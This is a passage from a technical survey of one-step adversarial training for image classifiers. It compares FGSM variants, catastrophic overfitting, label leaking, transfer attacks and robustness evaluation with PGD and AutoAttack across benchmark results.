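The penalty multiplies a weight's distance from the average by about 0.007 when that distance is 5w̄, and by about 7.4 when it is 12w̄. It therefore barely affects ordinary weights but acts strongly on outliers. All three runs with the penalty stayed stable. An ordinary L2 penalty, which shrinks every weight, didn't prevent the loss of robustness, and clipping the outliers helped only partly.

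Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty on "unlearnable" data, whose training images contain a faint pattern for each class, added so that networks learn the patterns and then fail on clean images. With patterns of strength 6/255, clean accuracy was 10.1% after ordinary training and 86.5% with the penalty. At 8/255, the penalty raised it only from 9.9% to 46.6%. This is decent evidence that suppressing outlying weights can stop a network from relying on faint class patterns, but indirect evidence that such patterns cause collapse, since the penalty may also keep the loss surface smoother.

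A universal trigger should work on any image, so one could test for it by adding the perturbation made for a class on one image to other images and counting how often the network predicts that class. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports such transfer after collapse, but only for the label information of certain samples. This fits a weak trigger in some perturbations better than one fixed trigger for each class. Zhao and colleagues' own comparison is also consistent with this, since perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training.

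### How the explanations fit together

Label reading nearly always involves a bent loss surface. An FGSM step made with a wrong label k starts by raising the loss on k. If the network predicts k at the end of the step, the loss on k has almost certainly fallen below its starting value, so the surface must have bent along the way. But a bent surface doesn't imply label reading, because the loss can rise and come back down while the network predicts the true class throughout.

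The degenerate minimum of Tramèr and colleagues covers both networks that infer the label from the perturbation and networks that have a curved loss surface but don't infer the label. The random-label test distinguishes the two. At 16/255, the network that He and colleagues trained inferred the label from the perturbation on nearly every image. At 8/255, this accounts for a large minority of images, and a curved loss surface alone may account for the rest.

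Label reading may not be necessary for collapse. In the table above, two collapsed networks that had lost all their robustness to AutoAttack scored lower on FGSM images than on clean ones. The drop was 4 points for the network trained by Zhao and colleagues and 5 points for one of Gomes's. These scores show no sign of label reading, though only a random-label test could rule it out.

Leaving the true label out of the generator is a weak defence against label leaking during training. The predicted label matches the true one on most training images, so a network trained on FGSM-pred could learn to infer it from the perturbation just as well. Using the predicted label does remove one source of inflated scores when measuring robustness. A network that infers this label from the perturbation only recovers its own prediction, so its accuracy can't rise above its clean accuracy.

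Step l.l. has the same weakness, as Na and colleagues' network shows. Even with a random target, step rnd. pushes down the class that a confident network predicts. To read the label from the perturbation, the network would have to recognise the class the step pushed down and ignore the one it pushed up. That may be harder to learn, so step rnd. may leak less, but neither Na and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested this.

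### An experiment to separate cause from effect

A random-label test on a trained network can't show whether inferring labels from the perturbation caused the collapse or followed it. One way to find out would be to prevent the network from inferring labels this way during training while still allowing the loss surface to curve.

Researchers could add a second set of perturbed images to each batch in FGSM training, making each perturbation with a randomly chosen wrong label but training the network to predict the image's true class. A network that reads labels from perturbations would misclassify these images, which would raise the loss. A network that doesn't would classify them easily, because a step away from a wrong class rarely makes the true class harder to recognise. A control run would add the same number of images with random-sign perturbations, in case extra images of any kind delay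 the collapse.

If the control runs collapsed and the others didn't, the collapse would require the model to read the label from the perturbation. If both collapsed while agreement with random labels stayed near 10%, a curved loss surface would be enough to cause it. The test would need several seeds at both 8/255 and 16/255, since the answer could well depend on the perturbation budget. Saving the weights every hundred batches would also show whether agreement with random labels rises before or after accuracy under PGD falls.

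The same design would work for step l.l. and step rnd. with one change. Because neither generator takes the true label as an input, the extra perturbations would lower the score of a randomly chosen wrong class instead of the predicted one. Running all four generators this way would show whether changing the label makes the perturbation harder for the network to decode, or only changes which test detects the decoding.

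## Training trials that change the start, length or norm of the step

Since 2020, most work on one-step training has kept FGSM's true label but added noise before computing the gradient, varied the step length, or replaced the L∞ step with a step for another norm. These trials therefore test what parts of the step other than the label contribute.

### Random-start FGSM

Wong and colleagues begin with noise η, which they draw for each number in the image uniformly between −ε and ε. They compute the gradient at the noisy image, take a sign step of size α and clip the total perturbation to the budget:

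$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big),\qquad \eta\sim U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d$$

Clipping usually makes this perturbation shorter than FGSM's. With α = ε, the noise points the same way as the step for about half the input values, and these change by exactly ε. The others change by between 0 and ε. The root-mean-square change is about 0.82ε, compared with ε for FGSM.

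The main trial used CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each row of the table averages three seeds, and the test is 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Start | Step size α | Root-mean-square change | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | ε | ε | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | ε | – | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | ε | 0.82ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 1.25ε | 0.89ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
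| Random | 2ε | ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Starting from perturbations left over from the previous batch, which belong to different images, worked almost as well as a random start. Stopping plain FGSM training just before it collapsed also gave 38.9%, so a good part of the benefit of these starts is that training can continue past that point.

The step of 2ε in the last row takes every number in the perturbation to the limit or beyond it, whatever the noise was, and clipping then leaves it at exactly ε or −ε. The noise still affects where the network computes its gradient, but none of it remains in the training image. Wong and colleagues suspect that the network collapses because it trains only on perturbations of a few fixed sizes. This is consistent with PGD's perturbations on a collapsed network, which fell more often between zero and the limit.

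They also compared their start with the earlier one of Tramèr and colleagues, who moved each number by ε/2 in a random direction and then by another ε/2 along the gradient's sign, so the total change to each number is either 0 or ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, ten networks trained this way averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points because some runs worked and others failed badly. Starting from uniform noise instead raised the average to 72.9%. Uniform noise with a full step of ε raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below 1 point.

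Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on small MNIST networks to find the share of images that were classified correctly and stayed so under every perturbation within ε = 0.1. The share was 96.8% for random-start training and 96.7% for training with 40-step PGD. MNIST is an easy dataset, but gradient masking cannot explain this robustness because the solver's result doesn't depend on finding a good attack.

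### N-FGSM

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that training with a random start on CIFAR-10 worked at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255 and above.

They blame the clipping, which makes the noise and the step compete for one budget. Suppose the noise has moved a pixel by 1.5ε and the step adds another ε. Clipping brings the pixel back to ε, which is where clipping the noise alone would have left it, so the step has contributed nothing. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image and doesn't clip the result to the budget:

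$$x'=x+\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim U[-k,k]^d$$

By default k = 2ε and α = ε, so a pixel can move by up to 3ε in training, although the limit in testing is still ε. The expected squared length of the perturbation is d(k²/3 + α²), where k²/3 is the variance of the noise. At these defaults, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 1.53ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued earlier that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. The results of Wong and colleagues fit this explanation well, since training survived with the shorter perturbations and collapsed with the two full-length ones. The results of de Jorge and colleagues don't fit it, though they come from the same task and the same kind of network.

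| Noise k | Step size α | Root-mean-square change | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | ε | 1.04ε | 47.9% |
| 0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.28ε | 0.0% |
| ε | 1.25ε | 1.38ε | 49.7% |
| 2ε | ε | 1.53ε | 48.1% |
| 2ε | 1.25ε | 1.70ε | 49.8% |

With a step of 1.25ε, training collapsed with the least noise but not with more, even though more noise made the perturbations longer. Perturbation length therefore can't explain the effect of noise that stays in the training image. The exact distribution of the noise seems unimportant, since normally distributed noise of the same variance gave nearly the same results. Noise without a gradient step gave little robustness except at small budgets.

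The next table shows accuracy under the same PGD test when the training and test budgets are equal. GradAlign is the penalty on misaligned gradients that Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ZeroGrad | 47.1% | 27.4% | 13.1% |
| GradAlign | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
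| N-FGSM | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| 2-step PGD | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| 10-step PGD | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with about a third of the computation. The two were close under AutoAttack, at 44.4% and 44.1% for 8/255 and at 19.0% and 18.4% for 16/255. Even 2-step PGD collapsed in some runs at 16/255, so a second gradient step doesn't always prevent collapse. On a WideResNet at 16/255, de Jorge and colleagues had to double N-FGSM's noise to 4ε.

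### ZeroGrad

ZeroGrad (Golgooni and colleagues) sets the smallest gradient entries, a fraction r of the total, to zero before taking the sign. This removes the entries whose signs are least reliable, but it also multiplies the length of the perturbation by √(1 − r). With r = 35% and no random start, the root-mean-square change is 0.81ε, almost the same as for random-start FGSM with α = ε. Stability under ZeroGrad could therefore come from dropping unreliable signs or from taking a shorter step. *FastAT Benchmark* also lists ZeroGrad among the methods that randomise the start, which would make the random start a third possible cause.

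De Jorge and colleagues tuned ZeroGrad separately for each budget. It never collapsed on CIFAR-10, but its robustness fell well behind that of N-FGSM as the budget grew. At 16/255 it had 75.4% clean accuracy and 13.1% under PGD, compared with 63.2% and 27.7% for N-FGSM. Training on weak perturbations would be expected to give high clean accuracy and low robustness. My guess is that the perturbations were weak because preventing collapse at a large budget means zeroing more gradient entries, but the trial doesn't test this.

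### SORA and overfitting to one step length

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a network can overfit to the length of the training step, which they call epsilon overfitting. They took a network that had collapsed during training at a fixed budget of 8/255 and moved images different distances forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255 but fell sharply at 2/255 and −6/255. The fall at −6/255 is surprising because a backward step should make an image easier to classify.

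To prevent collapse, De Jorge and colleagues had already tried multiplying the random-start perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1. On a WideResNet, this worked at every budget up to 16/255. But accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was only 39.4%, compared with 49.5% for N-FGSM, probably because the factors also halve the average perturbation.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, instead adjusts the step length to the curvature of the loss surface. It compares the gradient g at the start of the step with the gradient g′ at the perturbed image. Computing g′ takes little extra computation, because the weight update already requires backpropagation on the perturbed image, which only has to be continued to the input.

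PertAlign, the cosine between the two gradients, serves as a warning signal. In one CIFAR-10 run with FGSM, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The paper describes it as earlier than other signals, but in that run the alignment measure behind GradAlign began to fall at the same batch. PertAlign's clearer advantage is that it needs no extra gradient computation.

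The step rule uses a related number. With p = sign(g), let

$$v=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

Here v is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by its slope at the start. If the loss is quadratic along the step, the slope changes at a constant rate, and the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero. For example, if a step of α₀ halves the slope, v is 0.5 and the peak is at 2α₀. If v is 1 or more, there is no peak ahead, and SORA uses the longest step it allows, 2ε.

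SORA keeps a running average of v over batches, so α* is one number for the whole network. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and adds the resulting step to a random start without clipping to the budget. The numerator α₀ stays at 0.02 even though the steps vary, so α* is a rough estimate of the peak.

At ε = 8/255, the rule shortens the step only if v falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, this happened in only a few early batches. For the rest of training, SORA was in effect random-start FGSM with random step lengths and no clipping, so its CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about the adaptive rule. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, α* kept changing throughout training.

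The next table gives results at 8/255 on PathMNIST and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AAER, a method by Lin, Yu and Liu, penalises "abnormal" training examples.

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
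| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

The PathMNIST result is a serious problem for N-FGSM, which had looked dependable on the usual data sets. Teymourian and colleagues used one fixed configuration per method. They also searched for better baseline settings but found none that did well on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. On ImageNet-100, SORA leads slightly in robustness and by a large margin in clean accuracy.

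Like FGSM, SORA computes two gradients per update, and its measured overhead on PathMNIST was minimal. ELLE and MultiGrad also stayed robust there but needed far more time or memory. ELLE penalises a loss surface that isn't locally linear, and MultiGrad computes gradients at several random points.

On PathMNIST, the full SORA method scored 45.6% under 10-step PGD. It scored 17.2% without the adaptive step length and 34.1% with clipping. Without random sampling of step lengths it still scored 45.4%, which counts against the idea that a network needs to see many different lengths. However, that version keeps the random start, which provides some variety. PGD with 10 steps is also a fairly weak attack, since the full method scored about 10 points lower under AutoAttack.

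### Choosing the norm for each image

Mehouachi and Jabari leave out the noise and change the norm. They start from the observation that training collapsed at 8/255 under L∞ but not at 32/255 under L2, although the two perturbations differ greatly in length.

De Jorge and colleagues compared the norms more fairly by setting the L2 and L1 budgets to the length of a sign step, so that "8/255" on CIFAR-10 means an L2 length of 1.74 rather than 0.03. With these budgets, one-step training collapsed under both norms, and adding noise prevented the collapse. They note that it appeared at budgets well above those researchers normally use for L2 and L1, which would explain why it had seemed specific to L∞.

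Mehouachi and Jabari trained with the Lp steps between L2 and L∞ at ε = 8/255 and found a trade-off between stability and robustness. Training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Training with p of 32 or more was more robust at first and then collapsed. The threshold for collapse was a p of around 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10, higher on the house-number images of SVHN, and at or below 16 on CIFAR-100. But the perturbations at p = 4 are at most 13% as long as FGSM's, which is enough to explain both the stability and the weak robustness.

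Since no fixed p worked everywhere, they choose one for each image. Let θ be the angle between the gradient and its sign, which is wide when a few entries dominate. The rule aims for a step that closes a fraction β of that angle:

$$q=1+\frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta}-1\right),\qquad p=\frac{q}{q-1}$$

$$\Delta H=\sum_i\Big(\rho_i-\frac1d\Big)\log\rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_1}$$

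The entropy gap ΔH measures how quickly the step turns towards the gradient as p decreases from infinity. It is zero when all entries have the same magnitude. The formula is a first-order approximation, so the step turns through roughly the intended share of the angle.

For the gradient (4, 2, 1, 1), θ is 31° and ΔH is 0.35. With β = 0.01, the setting for CIFAR-10, the rule gives p ≈ 104, which is nearly FGSM. With β = 0.1, the setting for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it gives p ≈ 12 and a perturbation of about (0.95, 0.89, 0.83, 0.83) times ε. This perturbation is closer to the gradient's direction than FGSM's, but 12% shorter.

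On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet at 8/255, the adaptive method scored 51.3% under PGD and N-FGSM scored 49.5%. Under AutoAttack the scores were 42.4% and 41.7%, a smaller gap that is within the variation between seeds. At 16/255 the gap was larger, with scores of 25.9% and 22.5%.

Random-start FGSM has 0.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in one comparison and 35.8% under AutoAttack in another, with the same architecture. AutoAttack is the harsher test, so the two figures must come from different training runs, and the method is evidently close to collapse at this budget.

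### ImageNet at 6/255

Mehouachi and Jabari also fine-tuned an ImageNet network for 15 epochs. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Clean accuracy at 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% | 48.55% |
| Random-start FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% | 47.67% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% | 47.70% |
| Adaptive Lp | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% | 48.61% |

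Plain FGSM clearly collapses at 6/255, but adaptive Lp's 2.7-point lead over N-FGSM is much less certain, because Mehouachi and Jabari trained only their own method and took the results in the other three rows from de Jorge and colleagues.

Differences between papers can be larger than that. Wong and colleagues reported 30.2% for random-start FGSM at 4/255, while De Jorge and colleagues got 25.1% for the same method under PGD with the same number of steps and restarts. This suggests that the training recipe alone can move the result by 5 points. The 4/255 column also supports this. Plain FGSM didn't collapse there, but adaptive Lp still scored 2.5 points higher, so something other than preventing collapse must account for the difference.

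### One protocol for all methods

*FastAT Benchmark* removes this problem for smaller images by training more than twenty methods with the same code, architecture and schedule. Each network trains for 100 epochs, and the results are averages over three seeds. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and its standard deviation, at 8/255 for the two CIFAR data sets, along with training time on CIFAR-10.

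| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 14.9 ± 3.8% | 33 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 21.4 ± 2.2% | 16.3 ± 0.7% | 32 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.9 ± 2.2% | 25.0 ± 0.1% | 18.2 ± 1.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% | 18.8 ± 0.1% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 17.9 ± 0.2% | 94 |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 26.6 ± 0.1% | 19.9 ± 0.1% | 43 |
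| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% | 17.0 ± 0.1% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% | 117 |

Among the methods that need no more computation than FGSM, N-FGSM is the safest choice in these trials. ZeroGrad matches it on CIFAR-100, but its results vary more between runs on the other two data sets. LIET, a 2025 method that combines a better starting point with a penalty on inconsistent outputs, comes within half a point of the best PGD result on all three data sets and takes well under half the time on CIFAR-10.

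The one-step methods also average their weights, so the last row is the fair comparison for them. Averaging raised PGD's score on CIFAR-10 by 6 points, which is more than the difference between most of the one-step methods. A method can also score well on one data set and poorly on another. NuAT, which penalises changes in the network's outputs, reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100.

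The 37.3% for plain FGSM comes from its best checkpoint, because the benchmark tests the one with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. A later collapse would not affect the score, and Pan's FGSM runs, with very similar settings, collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The benchmark does not include SORA, so SORA's results have no independent check.

### Separating the norm from noise and regularisation

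Mehouachi and Jabari later ran adaptive Lp training in the benchmark's code, changing only the attack step. They also tried adding a noisy start and a consistency term, both of which the strongest one-step methods share. The consistency term penalises the squared difference between the network's logits at the start and end of the step. Most usefully, they trained FGSM with the same additions.

| Step | Noisy start and consistency term | Clean | AutoAttack | Time relative to FGSM |
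|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 69.2% | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive Lp | No | 82.2% | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| FGSM | Yes | 71.1% | 45.96% | 1.40 |
| Adaptive Lp | Yes | 78.2% | 49.62% | 1.42 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that changing the norm helps by itself. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 9.5 points with no noise, no penalty and almost no extra time. N-FGSM scored slightly higher in the same benchmark, at 47.8%, so adding noise to a sign step helps about as much as changing the norm.

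The 49.62% is a result for the whole combination, and the third row shows that little of it depends on the norm. One of the three FGSM runs collapsed at epoch 37, and its best checkpoint scored 39.2%. The other two averaged 49.3%, only 0.3 points below adaptive Lp with the same additions. When training doesn't collapse, the adaptive norm makes almost no difference to robustness, though it adds about 3 points of clean accuracy. Its main benefit may be that training collapses less often, but one collapse in three runs against none in three is weak evidence for that.

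Adaptive Lp doesn't always prevent collapse either. When it was used alone on CIFAR-100, with the β that Mehouachi and Jabari had chosen on CIFAR-10, training collapsed late in the run. The selected checkpoint came from before the collapse and scored 24.3%. With the noisy start and consistency term, training was stable and reached 26.4%.

Even the 9.5-point gain can't be attributed to the step's direction alone, because every Lp step with finite p is both shorter than FGSM's and closer to the gradient. At p = 104, a perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image is at least 7% shorter. The comparison lacks an FGSM run that shortens each image's sign step to the L2 length of its adaptive Lp step. If that run were just as stable, the gain would come from the shorter length, and using the participation ratio would amount to choosing a smaller ε.

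## One-step methods as attacks: strength, transfer and evaluation

A trained network no longer adapts to the generator, so generators can be compared as attacks by how far each one lowers the network's accuracy. Results for undefended networks conflict. Kurakin and colleagues found that at ε = 16 an undefended Inception v3 kept 36.7% accuracy on ImageNet under FGSM and 29.5% under step l.l., so step l.l. was the stronger attack. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* found FGSM stronger on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

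### Which step does more damage to an undefended network

The two ImageNet figures come from different networks, one trained for 90,000 steps and the other for about 150,000. The same paper's transfer experiments allow a fairer comparison because they include FGSM attacks on fully trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues later ran step l.l. on the same two architectures. The table combines error rates from both papers at ε = 16. In the last two columns, an image counts as an error only if its true class fell out of the network's five most likely classes.

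| Undefended network | FGSM | Step l.l. | FGSM, top five | Step l.l., top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 65–66% | 70–71% | 46% | 43% |
| Inception v4 | 62% | 60% | 40% | 31% |

With equal training, the advantage of step l.l. on Inception v3 shrinks from 7 points to about 5. It has no advantage on Inception v4, although the FGSM figures come from only 1,000 images and are uncertain by about 3 points. FGSM reduces top-five accuracy more than step l.l. does on both networks.

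The number of classes may explain the top-five result. FGSM raises the logits of the most likely wrong classes, and on ImageNet a dog image has many of these, so the true class can drop several places. Step l.l. lowers the logits of those classes along with that of the true class, so the true class is more likely to stay near the top. But this reasoning implies that FGSM should be the stronger attack, so it can't explain why step l.l. causes more errors overall on Inception v3.

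Training with label smoothing is the better candidate explanation there. If it makes FGSM fail on images where the network is very confident, FGSM could cause fewer errors overall and still push the true class far down on other images, as in the Inception v3 row. Repeating the FGSM attack on the same network with an unsmoothed loss would test this.

*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) compared FGSM with a one-step attack towards random classes on two small undefended networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.6% under FGSM and 46.4% under the random-class step. On MNIST it was 90.7% and 96.4%. This agrees with the CIFAR-100 result, but the size of the gap is doubtful because a much stronger multi-step attack towards random classes in the same experiments raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.3% to 85.7%, which suggests that something was wrong with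 the targeted attacks.

How well a target-class step works also depends heavily on the class. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, tried to turn an image of the digit 1 into each of the other nine digits with a single sign step. They reached 8 at ε = 0.1 and 7 at ε = 0.15, but never reached 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9, even at ε = 0.4. FGSM also tends to turn 1s into 8s, the easiest target, without being given a target class. At ε = 0.2, it did so for 52% of the 1s in the test set. A generator that always picks the least likely class will probably pick one that is hard to reach.

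A targeted step can miss its target class and still fool the network. A step from 1 towards 0 may end at 8, which counts as a network error in the ImageNet and CIFAR comparisons but as a failed attack for Wei and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues required their ImageNet attacks to reach a random target class, which they considered strictly harder and more meaningful than causing any mistake.

### Accuracy that rises with ε

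Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with step l.l. examples and plotted its accuracy under each one-step generator as ε increased. Under some generators, accuracy rose with ε over part of the range, which they attributed to label leaking.

Results from their undefended networks suggest another cause. Under step l.l., accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16 for the ordinary Inception v3, and from 30.0% to 31.6% for the deeper version. Neither network had trained on perturbed images, so neither could have learned to infer labels from perturbations. With 50,000 test images, random variation is also an unlikely explanation.

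A likelier explanation is that the longer step overshoots. A sign step changes every pixel value by exactly ε, so the test at ε = 16 doesn't include the perturbations from the test at ε = 8. The network may therefore misclassify an image after the shorter step but classify it correctly after the longer one. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every tested length up to ε removes the rise in accuracy.

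### True labels in robustness tests

Label leaking was also why Kurakin and colleagues advised using the predicted label instead of the true one in robustness tests.

Strong multi-step tests, including PGD as Mądry and colleagues ran it, mostly use the true label. Label leaking is less of a concern in these tests because it disappeared under multi-step attacks.

Counting every misclassified clean image as a failure would deal with the same problem. The clean image is itself within the perturbation budget, so a network that misclassifies it isn't robust on that image, whatever it predicts after the perturbation. On the remaining images, the predicted label is the true label, so FGSM and FGSM-pred produce the same perturbation.

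Neither remedy makes a one-step test reliable. Under the stricter scoring, the FGSM-trained ImageNet network that leaked labels would score between 63.6% and 76.6% at ε = 16, instead of 87.0%. Unlike 87.0%, that range is possible for a robust network, but it is still far too high to be believable.

### Transfer between undefended networks

To measure transfer, Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images using one network, the source, and classified them with another, the target. Their transfer rate is calculated over the images that the source classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed, and is the share of these that the target also misclassified when perturbed. The table gives results at ε = 16, in both directions, for two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training images. Its last column is the target's error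 rate on all 1,000 perturbed images.

| Attack | Errors on the source | Transfer rate | Errors on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65–66% | 56–58% | 52% |
| Basic iterative (repeats FGSM) | 78–79% | 41–46% | 50–51% |
| Iterative least-likely | 99–100% | 13–15% | 32–35% |

FGSM clearly has the highest transfer rate, and the paper concludes that one-step attacks are the best choice against a network whose weights the attacker doesn't know. It suggests that multi-step attacks overfit to the source network.

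The last column only partly supports this. FGSM and the basic iterative attack cause almost the same number of errors on the target. FGSM looks better by transfer rate because it fools the source network on fewer images, and these are probably the easier ones, which would fool many networks. FGSM does lead on top-five error, with 28–29% on the target compared with 17–19% for the basic iterative attack.

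The iterative least-likely attack transfers badly by either measure. Networks like these misclassify about 22% of clean images, so the attack adds only 10 to 13 points to the error rate. It takes as many steps as the basic iterative attack, so most of the difference between them must come from aiming at the least likely class. With a single step, aiming there seems to matter much less. FGSM perturbations made on Inception v4 caused error rates of 47–51% on Inception v3, and step l.l. perturbations caused 44% when Tramèr and colleagues measured them.

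Transfer also improves as ε increases. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target model grew by more than 20%.

### Transfer to a network trained on step l.l.

Multi-step attacks defeated the adversarially trained ImageNet network, but they transferred poorly, so Kurakin and colleagues thought the network had some indirect protection against black-box attackers. This reasoning doesn't cover one-step perturbations made on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested these on 10,000 images, using step l.l. at ε = 16.

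| Network used to make the perturbations | Errors of ordinary Inception v3 | Errors of step l.l.-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| The network under test | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

In the white-box test, where perturbations came from the network being tested, the step l.l.-trained network's error rate was 43 points lower than the ordinary network's. With black-box perturbations from Inception v4, the difference was 7.5 points. Training therefore gave some protection against black-box attacks, but the white-box one-step test overstated that protection several times over. When Tramèr and colleagues added FGSM and other attacks from several source networks, the step l.l.-trained network's highest error rate was 40.8%. FGSM was the strongest black-box attack in their tests.

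Their MNIST experiments give the same result for FGSM-pred, which they used in training to avoid label leaking. A network trained this way misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM images generated from its own gradients and 29.3% of those generated from another network's. Training without the true label therefore didn't prevent the network's own gradients from producing weaker perturbations.

A network can pass a transfer test and still not be robust. Training Inception v3 partly on perturbations from fixed networks lowered its highest black-box error rate from 40.8% to about 34%. A larger network trained this way came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers had no access to its weights. But multi-step white-box attacks defeated these networks about as easily as the one trained on step l.l. alone.

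### A random first step

To get away from the curved loss surface around each image, the attack that Tramèr and colleagues proposed uses part of the budget, α, for a random sign step and the rest for a gradient step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x'&=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(n),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,I)\\
x_{\text{adv}}&=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(x',y)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

This is the FGSM version. The step l.l. version subtracts the second step and uses the least likely class as the label. Both require one gradient computation. With α = ε/2, as in the experiments, about half of the pixel values are unchanged, so the perturbation's L2 length is about 71% of that of an ordinary sign step.

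The table gives error rates at ε = 16 and compares the new attack with a two-step version of step l.l.

| Network | Step l.l. | Random step, then step l.l. | Two steps of step l.l. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on step l.l. | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on step l.l. | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

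On the step l.l.-trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate by 38 points, which is strong evidence that the original score reflected a misleading gradient. The random step also did better than a first step along the gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. That holds for this network, but on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 the two-step attack was still stronger than the attack with the random step.

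The undefended networks' error rates were also 6 to 10 percentage points higher, despite the shorter perturbation. On Inception v3, adding a random step therefore mattered about twice as much as choosing between FGSM and step l.l. But the random step reduced transfer, so it is the wrong choice for black-box attacks.

Even this improved attack is much too weak to measure robustness. The step l.l.-trained Inception v3 had 35.2% accuracy under it and 1.5% under the iterative least-likely attack at the same ε. The improved attack also stops being a useful test once a network trains on it. An MNIST network trained on its FGSM version scored above 90% on images from that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

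### Evaluation in 2026

Researchers now mostly report clean accuracy alongside accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack or both. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps as a standard measure, but warns that it is sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. AutoAttack removes the need to choose most of these settings and is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

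According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), one of AutoAttack's three gradient-based parts raises the loss and the other two target chosen classes. The paper also cites a 2019 checklist under which researchers should use several kinds of attack, check that each has converged, and design attacks for the particular defence.

Papers about one-step training follow the same practice. *FastAT Benchmark* tests each network with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and another strong attack, and reports no one-step accuracy. Its results show why PGD alone isn't enough. On CIFAR-10, the one-step training method SSAT scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD, close to N-FGSM's 53.1%, but 38.3% under AutoAttack, compared with N-FGSM's 47.8%.

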